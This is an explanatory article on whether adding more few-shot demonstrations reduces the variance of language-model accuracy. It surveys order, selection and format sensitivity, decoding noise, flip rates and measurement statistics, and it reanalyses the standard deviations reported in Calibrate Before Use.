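# Does Adding More Demonstrations Reduce Variance in Few-Shot Language Model Accuracy?

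## Few-shot prompts and why their accuracy varies

Few-shot prompting gives a language model a task by placing a few solved examples before the question. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. If the text is a series of film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and it ends with a new, unlabeled review, the most likely next token is usually a label for that review. The model's weights do not change in the process. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) popularized the technique by showing that OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, could translate, do arithmetic and answer factual questions in this way.

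In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3's accuracy on a single task could range from near chance to near the best published results, depending on which examples the prompt contained and their order. They tried up to sixteen examples and concluded that adding more "does not necessarily reduce the variance in accuracy". Variance here loosely means how much accuracy changes when the prompt changes.

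### The parts of a prompt

A solved example in a prompt, input and answer together, is a demonstration. The new question at the end is the query. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the whole prompt as

q₁ a₁ q₂ a₂ … qₖ aₖ q\*

where each qᵢ is an input, aᵢ is its correct answer, and q\* is the query. The number k is the shot count. A zero-shot prompt has k = 0 and contains only the query, usually with an instruction; a one-shot prompt has a single demonstration. For GPT-3 "few" typically meant 10 to 100, because that was how many fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. Later models accept far longer inputs, which made many-shot prompting possible, with dozens to thousands of demonstrations. The experiments in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) used prompts of up to 80,000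 tokens, and accuracy was still rising past 2,000 demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three choices in building a prompt. The first is the format, the template for arranging the prompt's parts. For example, it might put "Input:" before each review and "Sentiment:" before each label, use a question-and-answer layout, or resemble a web page. The second is the set of demonstrations, which an evaluator usually draws at random from a larger set of labelled examples called the demonstration pool. The third is the order of the demonstrations.

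The evaluator then turns the model's output into an answer. For classification, the classic method is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the label names immediately after the query. If "Positive" gets 0.30 and "Negative" gets 0.20, with the rest spread over tokens that are not labels, rescaling the two to add up to one gives 0.60 and 0.40, and the evaluator records "Positive". When the options were longer than a word, the GPT-3 researchers mostly compared likelihood per token, so that long options were not penalized for their length. For chat systems, the standard method is now to let the model write its answer and extract the label from the text. Researchers still use label probabilities for open models. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) use them for five small ones.

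Accuracy is the share of test queries the model labels correctly, and it can change sharply because a small change in probability can change a label. A query with a 0.52 probability of "Positive" changes its label if that probability falls by 0.03, while a query at 0.95 does not. A prompt that pushes every query slightly towards "Negative" can therefore change a large share of the answers while barely changing most of the probabilities.

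### What moves the score

Reordering as few as two demonstrations can change accuracy substantially. Zhao and colleagues tested a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, a task where guessing scores about 50%. The prompt contained one negative review, which called a film "fairly lame", and one positive review, which called a film "quiet, introspective and entertaining". The model scored 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with the positive review first. The two prompts differed only in the order of the reviews, and the test was the same.

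That pair is probably not typical, and the model is small and long out of date. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, ranging from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 Nano. It built ten demonstration sets per task, with 8 to 28 demonstrations per prompt, put each set into ten orders, and scored every combination on the same 500 queries. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points when the demonstrations changed and the ordering rule stayed the same (selection sensitivity), and about 2.0 points when the same demonstrations were rearranged (order sensitivity). For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.0 for selection and 2.3 for order. These standard deviations aren't directly comparable with the 37-point fall, which is a difference between two scores. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the best and worst of ten prompts lie about three standard deviations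 apart, or around six points here. That is far less than 37 points, but it is often more than the difference between competing models.

Format also makes accuracy vary, and can be the largest source of variation. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 reasonable set-ups, varying the order of the answer options, the template and the way of reading the answer. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy ranged from 31% to 89%. The choice between parsing a written answer and comparing likelihoods affected accuracy more than the template or the option order did. All the tests were zero-shot, so they don't show whether demonstrations would have narrowed the range.

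There is some evidence that adding demonstrations makes models less sensitive to small changes of template. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared templates that differed in details such as letter case and separators. They broke the model's output score down into contributions from groups of words and measured how much those contributions shifted between templates, on a scale with a maximum of 2. They did not measure accuracy directly. Across 50 open models, the shift ranged from 1.27 to 1.75 and tended to be smaller in models that gave more consistent answers. In the models they tested with one, two and three demonstrations, the shift was always smaller than with zero-shot prompts, and for most of them the largest drop came with the first demonstration.

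Random decoding is the only source of variation unrelated to the prompt. When a model writes text, the software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It divides every token's score by a setting called temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. At temperature 0, the software always picks that token, and repeated runs should match exactly.

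Repeated runs of the same prompt often give different results, even at temperature 0. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight tasks at temperature 0, and on some tasks the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points of accuracy. Prompts with three or five demonstrations were about as unstable as zero-shot prompts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the main cause to how servers batch requests from many users. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In the lab's test, a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests at temperature 0. All 1,000 matched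 for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the lab used arithmetic that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Some current models, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, averages three runs at the default temperature for such models. The remaining noise can be small. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), three runs of GPT-5 on one few-shot prompt each succeeded about 96% of the time. Still, decoding noise sets a minimum for the total variation, and there is little reason to expect extra demonstrations to lower that minimum much.

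### Why more demonstrations ought to help

The case for adding demonstrations rests on the statistics of averages. Suppose each demonstration supplied an independent, noisy hint about how to do the task, and the model in effect averaged the hints. Let one hint have a standard deviation of σ. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of k hints has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k, and the standard deviation of the average is

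σ / √k.

A spread of 20 points at one demonstration would become 10 at four, 5 at sixteen and 2 at a hundred. Halving the spread would always take four times as many demonstrations, but adding demonstrations would always reduce it.

Two simpler arguments also suggest that adding demonstrations reduces variance. First, larger random samples look more like the pool they come from. If a large pool has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, four random draws all carry the same label one time in eight, while sixteen do so about once in 33,000. Second, if the prompt is long enough to hold the entire pool, there is no choice of demonstrations left to vary. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), for example, some datasets ran out of examples before the prompt was full. Order, format and decoding can still change the score.

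The argument also has a theoretical version. Many researchers have modelled few-shot prompting as Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with several hypotheses about the task and reweights them as evidence arrives. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) proves that the ideal predictor of this sort gives the same answer whatever the order of the demonstrations. The weight of each hypothesis depends on a product of likelihoods, which is the same in any order. Such a learner should also generally grow more certain with more demonstrations.

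### Why a prompt need not behave like an average

The result for the reversed prompt conflicts with this account. A system that averaged its demonstrations, or followed Bayes' rule on independent examples, would have scored the same in both orders, but GPT-3 2.7B lost 37 points. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the account more formally in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They found that the models violated a consistency condition that every Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the data carries no information, and that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data at the rate Bayesian learning predicts.

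One reason is that the models read a prompt from left to right, as one continuous document. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, warned that a model may not treat demonstrations as "parallel and independent" cases. In a French-to-English test with a bare template, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 33.3 with no demonstrations, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. From the outputs, they judged that the model had taken the single demonstration as the start of a story and carried its meaning over into the translation. They also thought that a large number of demonstrations could fix this, so the result is evidence against the idea that demonstrations average out like independent samples, but not against longer prompts. It may be odd to expect a model to ignore order, since order matters in nearly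 all the text it learns from.

They also suggested that demonstrations mainly identify the task. GPT-3 had already learned French in training, and a few sentence pairs could hardly have taught it more. If that is right, most of the benefit should come from the first few demonstrations, and the fiftieth should add little information. Consistent with this, Qin and colleagues observed that template sensitivity dropped sharply at the first demonstration. Similarly, Dikaios and colleagues found that a few representative demonstrations often matched or beat larger sets when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another.

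The averaging formula can also fail because it assumes that errors are independent. If the errors from any two demonstrations have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average falls towards σ√ρ as k grows, rather than towards zero. With σ at 20 points and ρ at only 0.25, the spread never gets below 10 points, however many demonstrations the prompt holds. Errors that come from the model itself, such as a bias towards the last label in the prompt, are the kind that many demonstrations would share.

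### Three questions in one

"Do more demonstrations make the model more reliable?" runs together three questions whose answers can differ.

The narrowest question is whether two people who each draw their own k demonstrations get closer accuracy scores when k is larger. At zero-shot there are no demonstrations to choose or reorder, so selection and order sensitivity are exactly zero, and the first demonstration can only raise them, even as it makes the model less sensitive to its template. What matters is how the spread changes as more demonstrations are added after the first.

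Adding demonstrations can raise a prompt's average accuracy without reducing its variance. According to the survey by Luo and colleagues, average accuracy usually rises with more demonstrations, but the gains taper off. The GPT-3 researchers found larger k (more demonstrations) "usually but not always better". Recent results are also mixed. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), the average score over several models (macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight) rose from 0.351 with no demonstrations to 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved at each step, Llama 3.1 8B got worse at four before reaching its best at twelve, and Qwen3 8B peaked at four.

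Even when accuracy is stable, individual answers may still change. On a two-label task, two prompts that each score 80% may disagree on as many as 40% of the queries if their mistakes fall on different queries. The share of queries whose answer changes with the prompt is the flip rate. Decoding noise alone can make it large. On 100 college mathematics questions, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o, given the same five demonstrations each time, returned the same answer in all ten runs on only half of them. Such changes may hardly affect a benchmark score, because many of them cancel, but the flip rate matters more than accuracy for a patient whose message the model sorts as urgent under one prompt and routine under another.

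## What "variance" means here and how to measure it

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, but most papers report its square root, the standard deviation, which has the same unit as accuracy. If prompts average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and their scores roughly follow a bell curve, about two thirds score between 78% and 82%.

### A table of accuracies

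Suppose an evaluator draws several demonstration sets and runs each one in several orders, always on the same test queries. Let a(i,j) be the accuracy with set i in order j. The results fill a table, as in this invented example (accuracy in %):

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 80 | 84 | 82 |
| Set 2 | 74 | 78 | 76 |
| Set 3 | 86 | 90 | 88 |

Order sensitivity is the standard deviation along each row, averaged over the rows. Every row here has a standard deviation of 2 points, so order sensitivity is 2 points. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation down each column, averaged over the columns, which is 6 points here. The ratio r is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity. Here r is 3, so replacing the demonstrations changes accuracy more than reordering them does. A single demonstration has only one possible order, so order sensitivity is zero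 at k = 1 and cannot be lower at any larger k.

These definitions come from Li and colleagues. To put sets with different texts in "the same order", they sorted each set alphabetically, by label and then by text, and applied the same shuffle to every sorted set. For classification, they used twice as many examples as labels. If each set held two examples per label, a given shuffle puts the labels in the same positions in every set, so the prompts in a column share a label pattern but differ in their texts.

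They filled one ten-by-ten table for each pairing of 15 models with seven datasets. The average sensitivities were 1.97 points for order and 2.25 for selection, which gives a ratio r of about 1.14. The ratio was 1.09 for classification and 1.46 for tasks where the model writes out a solution. Across models it ranged from 0.85 for GPT-5 Nano to 1.67 for Gemma 3 27B. The averages are somewhat higher than the typical case, since about two thirds of the 105 pairings fall below the average order sensitivity. At the high end, Llama 3 8B had 8.8 points for order and 13.2 for selection on DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics.

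None of this shows how extra demonstrations affect variance, because Li and colleagues never varied the shot count within a dataset. Order sensitivity was 2.7 points both on a four-topic news dataset, with 8 demonstrations per prompt, and on DBPedia, with 28, but the datasets differ in much more than prompt length.

Only their measurements are worth relying on, because their account of earlier work contains errors. Their bibliography credits *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* to Zhao and others, but it is by Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021). They also misreport the 2021 GPT-3 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who blamed a bias towards answers near the end of the prompt, not the model's reliance on early examples.

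### When the best order depends on the set

The invented table is unusually tidy because order 2 is best for every set. Two sets and two orders could instead have scores of 90 and 80 in the first row and 80 and 90 in the second. Every row and column then has a standard deviation of 7.1 points, so r is exactly 1. But both sets and both orders average 85, so all the spread comes from how sets and orders combine, which statisticians call an interaction.

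Both sensitivities contain the interaction in full. If accuracy is the sum of an overall mean, a set effect, an order effect and an interaction, all independent, then approximately

(order sensitivity)² = order variance + interaction variance

(selection sensitivity)² = set variance + interaction variance

A large interaction therefore pushes r towards 1. The averages above would fit a case where no order is better than another across sets, sets differ in quality by about 1.1 points (√(2.25² − 1.97²)), and the interaction contributes about 2.0 points. This extreme case is probably not the true one, but the two averages can't rule it out. Comparable sensitivities therefore don't imply that order and selection have comparable effects of their own.

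The interaction also makes a single row or column unreliable. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) measured order sensitivity on film reviews, using the F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) in place of accuracy. With everything except the order fixed at one random choice, the standard deviation for Flan-T5, a small Google model, was 3.0 points. Repeating this for 20 random choices of everything else and averaging reduced it to 0.9. For the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, the figures were 0.96 and 0.46.

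Pecher and colleagues then scored each factor's importance as the standard deviation it contributes, minus the standard deviation that all other factors contribute together, divided by the total. Demonstration order scored −0.28 on average for tasks with two labels and 0.16 for tasks with more. Li and colleagues' classification tasks all had at least four labels, so the two papers' results conflict less than they first appear to.

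Because the importance score is relative, it can't show by itself whether adding demonstrations reduces variance. For Zephyr on film reviews, the importance of demonstration selection fell from 0.39 to 0.02 as the number of examples per label rose from two to ten. This could mean that accuracy became less sensitive to selection, or that other sources of variation grew. Comparing the absolute standard deviations would distinguish between these explanations.

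Other studies calculate spread from different cells of the table. Zhao and colleagues drew five sets of demonstrations and put each in one arbitrary order, which amounts to taking one cell from each of five rows. Their standard deviations combine the effects of selection, order and their interaction, so they are larger than selection sensitivity alone.

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) averaged out the effect of example order. For each of eight older models (up to 13 billion parameters) and eight datasets, Schoch and Ji drew five sets of 20 examples and shuffled each set 20 times. They scored the prompt after every added example and averaged over the 20 shuffles before computing a standard deviation across the five sets. This averaging removes most of the order effect. For example, a spread of 4 points between orders would add only about 0.9 points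 (4/√20) to the spread between the averages. The averaged curves rose until about eight examples and then flattened, but accuracy in individual shuffles kept fluctuating up to 20 examples, and a single deployed prompt is subject to that fluctuation.

### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Accuracy spread can't show which queries a model gets right. Suppose two prompts, A and B, each answer 500 four-label queries, with these invented results:

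| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 370 | 30 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Both prompts score 80%, so accuracy does not change, even though 60 queries went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If 20 of the 70 queries that both prompts got wrong also received a different wrong label, then 80 of the 500 answers changed, a flip rate of 16%.

Papers define flip rate differently. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* reports the share of predictions that change when the demonstrations are reshuffled, averaged over three shuffles, which would give 16% here. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, count only changes in correctness, which would give 12%. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) also reports a correct-to-wrong rate, which is 6% here over all 500 queries, as in that paper, or 7.5% over only the 400 that prompt A answered correctly.

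Another definition depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts a question as flipping if its answer changes under any of several arrangements of the multiple-choice options. Each extra arrangement gives a question another chance to flip, so the rate can rise but not fall. A flip rate counted this way over ten shuffles is therefore not comparable with an average over three pairs.

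In practice, many answers often flip while accuracy barely changes. In Dutta and colleagues' study of models compressed by storing their weights with less precision, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers changed between right and wrong. Their flip rates on multiple-choice tasks would have been 20–40% higher if they had also counted changes from one wrong answer to another.

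Dutta and colleagues explain why so many changes cancel even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. The margin, the gap between the model's probabilities for its top two options, is smaller when the model is wrong, so small disturbances change wrong answers more often than right ones. With one method of compressing Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers changed and 13.2% of the wrong ones did. The disturbance there was compression rather than a new set of demonstrations, but the explanation doesn't depend on the type of disturbance.

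Some answers change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. In the three GPT-5 runs in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, overall success barely moved, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. *Labels, Sources and Routes* measures the share of answers that change when the same prompt is repeated and subtracts it from the share that change under a new prompt. The difference is the share due to the new prompt, although it doesn't identify which answers changed because of it. Li and colleagues report no such baseline for GPT-5 Nano, so some of that model's sensitivity to the order and selection of demonstrations may be decoding noise.

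### Distributional stability

Flip rates depend on where the model's probabilities fall relative to a tie. Wang and Xia (2026), in *Stability of In-Context Learning*, define stability on the probabilities themselves. Fix a query, and draw two independent demonstration sets of size k. Let p and p′ be the model's output distributions for that query under the two prompts, and d a measure of the distance between distributions. The model is stable at k if

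Pr( d(p, p′) ≤ τ ) ≥ 1 − ξ

The tolerance τ (tau) is the largest distance that still counts as agreement, and ξ (xi) is the largest share of prompt pairs that may exceed it. With τ = 0.05 and ξ = 0.1, at least 90% of prompt pairs must give distributions within 0.05 of each other.

One choice for d is total variation distance, which for two labels is the absolute difference in the probability of either label. If one prompt gives "Positive" a probability of 0.52 and another gives it 0.49, the distance of 0.03 is within tolerance, but the predicted label flips. If one gives 0.95 and another 0.60, the label stays the same, but the distance is 0.35. A low flip rate therefore doesn't imply a stable distribution, or vice versa, unless the tolerance is very tight or the margins are wide.

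Stability in this sense doesn't measure quality. A model that assigned each label a probability of 0.5 on every query would be perfectly stable but useless. Accuracy isn't enough to establish stability either, since Wang and Xia warn that the output distribution may still be changing after accuracy plateaus.

Checking the definition takes many prompts. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of pairs fall within tolerance for one query, an evaluator needs 29 independent pairs with no failures, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That is 58 prompts per query at a single shot count, and some commercial services don't expose the probabilities.

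### Too few runs

Even a well-defined spread is easy to misread. None of the papers includes the calculations below, which use standard formulas and assume that scores are roughly normally distributed.

A standard deviation estimated from a handful of runs is imprecise. With five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true value spans about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a measured standard deviation of 2 points is consistent with a true value anywhere from 1.2 to 5.8 points. With ten runs, the interval is still 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

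Comparing two shot counts is harder because both estimates are noisy. With five runs at each, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for the difference to be significant in a standard F-test at the 5% level. With ten runs, the factor is 2.0. If quadrupling the demonstrations halved the spread, as the averaging formula predicts, the test would detect the difference about one time in five with five runs at each shot count, and about half the time with ten. A study with few runs can therefore easily miss a real gain in stability, and its plot of spread against k can rise or fall by chance.

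Small samples are common. For example, *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measures order sensitivity as the standard deviation over five random orders of one demonstration set. This standard deviation rises with k on reasoning tasks and stays low on classification. With only five orders, a doubling from one shot count to the next would be well within the noise. A consistent trend over many shot counts and tasks is better evidence than a change between two shot counts. The paper also repeats the measurement on a second, independently drawn set.

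Averaging over a full table makes the estimates more precise. If the rows were independent, ten rows of ten orders would estimate order sensitivity to within about 15%. The real precision is lower because every row in Li and colleagues' tables uses the same ten shuffles, and every column uses the same ten sets. For selection sensitivity especially, ten columns may give little more information than one.

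### A finite test set

Two equally good prompts rarely get the same score. Suppose switching prompts changes the correctness of 10% of 500 test items, or 50 items, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 items, which is 1.4 percentage points. Dividing by √2 gives the standard deviation of each score around their common mean, about 1 point. In general, if a share f of N items changes correctness, this standard deviation is √(f/(2N)).

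An evaluator would see this 1-point spread even if no prompt were truly better than another. Some of the smallest published sensitivities are about this size or smaller. For Gemma 3 27B on DBPedia, Li and colleagues measured an order sensitivity of 0.5 points, which random changes on only 3% of items would produce. The average of 2.0 points would need random changes on about 39% of items, so much of it probably reflects real differences between prompts.

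The spread also depends on the size of the test set. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* uses 250 test items per dataset, and at that size the same 10% rate of changes would spread accuracy by 1.4 points. Spreads from studies with test sets of different sizes therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same model and task.

More test items shrink only this part of the spread. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance of an evaluation into parts for the test items, the prompt variants and repeated runs, plus their interactions. Averaging over more items, variants or runs shrinks the corresponding part. More runs do not reduce the effect of choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method unless the evaluator also varies that choice.

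### A ceiling on accuracy

The spread in accuracy across prompts must shrink as average accuracy approaches 100%. Ok and colleagues prove a version of this for multiple-choice options, and the same argument works for demonstrations. Only one answer to a query is right, so a query whose answer changes between prompts must be wrong under at least one of them. With P prompts of average accuracy A, the share of queries whose answers change is at most P(1 − A). For example, two prompts averaging 99% can disagree on at most 2% of queries, so their accuracies can differ by at most 2 points, while two prompts averaging 60% can disagree on up to 80% of queries.

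Extra demonstrations usually raise average accuracy, which can shrink the spread in accuracy across prompts even if the model stays just as sensitive to its prompt. Suppose that changing prompts always shifts the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by the same small amount. The resulting shift in accuracy is proportional to A(1 − A), where A is accuracy. This product is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.0196 at 98%, so the spread in percentage points would fall about eightfold.

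Whether that counts as a gain in stability depends on the purpose. It helps anyone who only needs consistent scores, but to find out whether the model has become less sensitive to its prompt, researchers should also compare the spread in log-odds, or look at tasks where average accuracy has stopped rising as k increases.

Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate under reordered options fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), even where the cap was too loose to force this. But a low spread is not reassuring when accuracy is also low. On grade-school maths problems, Li and colleagues measured the same order sensitivity, about 1.2 points, for the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, though the small model averaged 21% accuracy and the large one 59%.

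### Sets that share examples

Two demonstration sets drawn at random from the same pool overlap more as they grow. Two sets of k examples from a pool of n share k²/n examples on average. TREC, a question-classification dataset, has 5,452 training examples. Two sets of 10 will almost never share an example, but two sets of 2,000 share about 734, more than a third of each. When the prompt holds the whole pool, selection sensitivity is zero because only one set is possible.

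Overlap between the sampled demonstration sets lowers the measured spread even before the prompts use the whole pool. If the spread came from a simple average over the demonstrations, drawing k of n examples without replacement would multiply the standard deviation by √((n − k)/(n − 1)). For TREC, the factor is 0.80 at 2,000 examples and 0.29 at 5,000. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* takes the first k examples from each of ten shuffles of the training set, so this effect applies to its longest TREC prompts.

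Schoch and Ji's design has the same problem on a small scale. All 20 shuffles in a trial use the same 20 examples. At k = 1, the shuffles mostly put different examples in the prompt, so the spread between them reflects selection. At k = 20, every prompt contains the same examples, so the spread reflects only their order. A curve of that spread against k would therefore shift from measuring the effect of selection to measuring the effect of order.

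The lower spread is real for someone who will always draw from the same pool, since their prompts do become more alike. It doesn't show that someone with a different pool would get the same accuracy. Pecher and colleagues varied the pool (which 1,000 examples had labels) separately from which of those examples went into the prompt. By their score, the choice of pool was important in 16 of 27 combinations of model and dataset.

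## The 2021 experiments that found no reliable gain in stability

The claim that extra demonstrations don't make few-shot accuracy steadier usually goes back to two 2021 papers, *Calibrate Before Use* by Zhao and colleagues and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* by Lu and colleagues. The first is mainly about correcting biases in a model's label probabilities, and the second is mainly about finding good demonstration orders without extra labelled data. Each covers the number of demonstrations in one short passage and a plot without printed values. *Calibrate Before Use* also includes a table of standard deviations at one, four and eight shots, which supports a narrower claim than the popular one.

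### Four film reviews in every order

Zhao and colleagues first fixed the number of demonstrations at four. They drew ten sets of four examples from SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and ran GPT-3 2.7B on all 24 orders of each set, for 240 prompts in total. Reordering could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. They concluded that order can matter at least as much as the choice of demonstrations.

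If those two scores are the extremes of one set's 24 orders, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the 39-point gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 points. A separate experiment in the same paper gave a similar standard deviation, 10.2, for the same model and dataset across five random sets of four demonstrations, each in one arbitrary order. Zhao and colleagues also plotted results for ten templates, and accuracy varied widely between demonstration sets under all of them.

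All of these prompts contained four demonstrations. The results show that four-shot accuracy was very unstable on this model, but not whether more demonstrations would have made it more stable.

### The sweep up to sixteen demonstrations

To test that, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on three datasets, using a different size of GPT-3 for each. They ran the 175-billion-parameter model on AGNews, which involves sorting news articles into four topics, and the 2.7-billion model on DBPedia, both with 0, 1, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. They ran the 13-billion model on MIT Director, which involves picking out the director's name from a sentence about a film, and stopped at eight demonstrations.

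The variance was still high with 16 examples. The paper's conclusion that adding examples "does not necessarily reduce the variance in accuracy" is weak, because a single counterexample makes it true even if extra demonstrations usually help. The heading above the passage is closer to the popular version of the claim, since it omits "necessarily" and describes the variance as persisting with more data and larger models.

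Only two curves extend to 16 shots, each from one model on one dataset. Zhao and colleagues stopped at eight everywhere else because longer prompts cost too much to run through OpenAI's paid service. On the third curve, for MIT Director, the standard deviation instead fell from 21.4 points with one demonstration to 1.9 with four and 0.5 with eight.

### Standard deviations at one, four and eight shots

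The table in the same paper covers far more than the plot, with eleven tasks and two sizes of GPT-3 for each. Each standard deviation comes from five demonstration sets, each in one order. Zhao and colleagues used the table to compare ordinary prompting with their correction for label bias, not to compare shot counts. These are the standard deviations for ordinary prompting, in percentage points. The larger model has 175 billion parameters in the first seven rows and 13 billion in the last four.

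| Task | 2.7B, 1 shot | 2.7B, 4 shots | 2.7B, 8 shots | Larger, 1 shot | Larger, 4 shots | Larger, 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 5.1 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| TREC (6 question types) | 6.4 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| CB (does a statement follow? 3 labels) | 16.6 | 11.9 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 19.4 | 11.3 |
| RTE (does a statement follow? 2 labels) | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 11.9 | 5.8 |
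| SST-2 (film reviews) | 7.9 | 10.2 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 4.4 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| LAMA (completing facts) | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| MIT Movies, genre | 11.4 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| MIT Movies, director | 13.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| ATIS flight requests, airline | 12.8 | 26.2 | 5.0 | 17.4 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| ATIS flight requests, departure date | 28.8 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

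The first six tasks are text classification, which gives 12 combinations of task and model. The standard deviation of accuracy rose in 10 of them between one and four demonstrations, then fell in 10 between four and eight. With eight demonstrations, it was higher than with one in 6 combinations and lower in the other 6. The average was 5.9 points with one demonstration, 9.6 with four and 5.6 with eight, so accuracy was about as unstable with eight as with one, and more unstable with four.

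The other five tasks require the model to produce a fact or copy out part of a sentence. On these tasks, the spread was smaller with eight demonstrations than with one in 9 of 10 combinations, and the average spread fell from 11.3 points to 7.0 to 3.2. If errors averaged out independently, eight demonstrations would have cut 11.3 to about 4.0, so the simple averaging formula comes surprisingly close here. On classification, the formula predicts a fall from 5.9 to 2.1, which didn't happen.

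Rising accuracy can't explain most of the gain in stability on the fact and extraction tasks. On MIT genre, the small model's average accuracy rose from 27% to 59%, which is too low for the ceiling on accuracy to narrow the spread, yet the spread fell by more than half. A more likely reason is that a single demonstration often didn't make clear what kind of answer to give. Schoch and Ji later found that, on nearly all of their models and datasets, one demonstration could greatly raise or lower accuracy relative to none, depending on the example.

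The one exception among the ten is the 13-billion model on MIT genre, and its eight-shot result looks like a copying error. Both model sizes have a mean of 59.0 and a standard deviation of 4.7 there, and both have corrected results of 59.1 and 4.8. Two models with very different one-shot scores (27% and 47%) are unlikely to match on all four numbers to the decimal. If the 13-billion model's cell is wrong, the only exception disappears. If the small model's cell is wrong, one of the nine falls has no reliable eight-shot value. Similarly, in the appendix, every number in GPT-2's row for LAMA matches the row for GPT-3 2.7B.

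From four to eight demonstrations, the spread fell in 19 of the table's 22 combinations. It rose at both steps in only one, DBPedia with the 175-billion model, where it went from 3.0 to 5.8 to 7.8. So the popular claim doesn't match the paper's numbers very well. But "the variance remains high" is a fair description of the spread at eight demonstrations. With a standard deviation of 5.6 points, two people who each drew their own eight demonstrations would get scores about six points apart on average.

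### How much weight the table can bear

Five runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation, so single cells in this table mean little. A difference between one shot and eight is statistically significant only if the standard deviation changed by a factor of at least 3.1. None of the 12 classification combinations changed that much, but 4 of the 10 fact and extraction combinations did, including both models on MIT Director.

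The direction of change across many rows is better evidence. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 10 of 12 rows would change in the same direction only about 4% of the time. This figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because each dataset appears in two rows that aren't fully independent.

The appendix includes a partial check with GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the duplicated LAMA row excluded, the spread fell from one to eight demonstrations on all four extraction tasks. On the six classification tasks, it rose in three and fell in three, as with GPT-3. But the average classification spread fell steadily, from 10.4 points with one demonstration to 9.3 with four and 6.0 with eight, so the peak at four demonstrations may be particular to GPT-3, or just noise.

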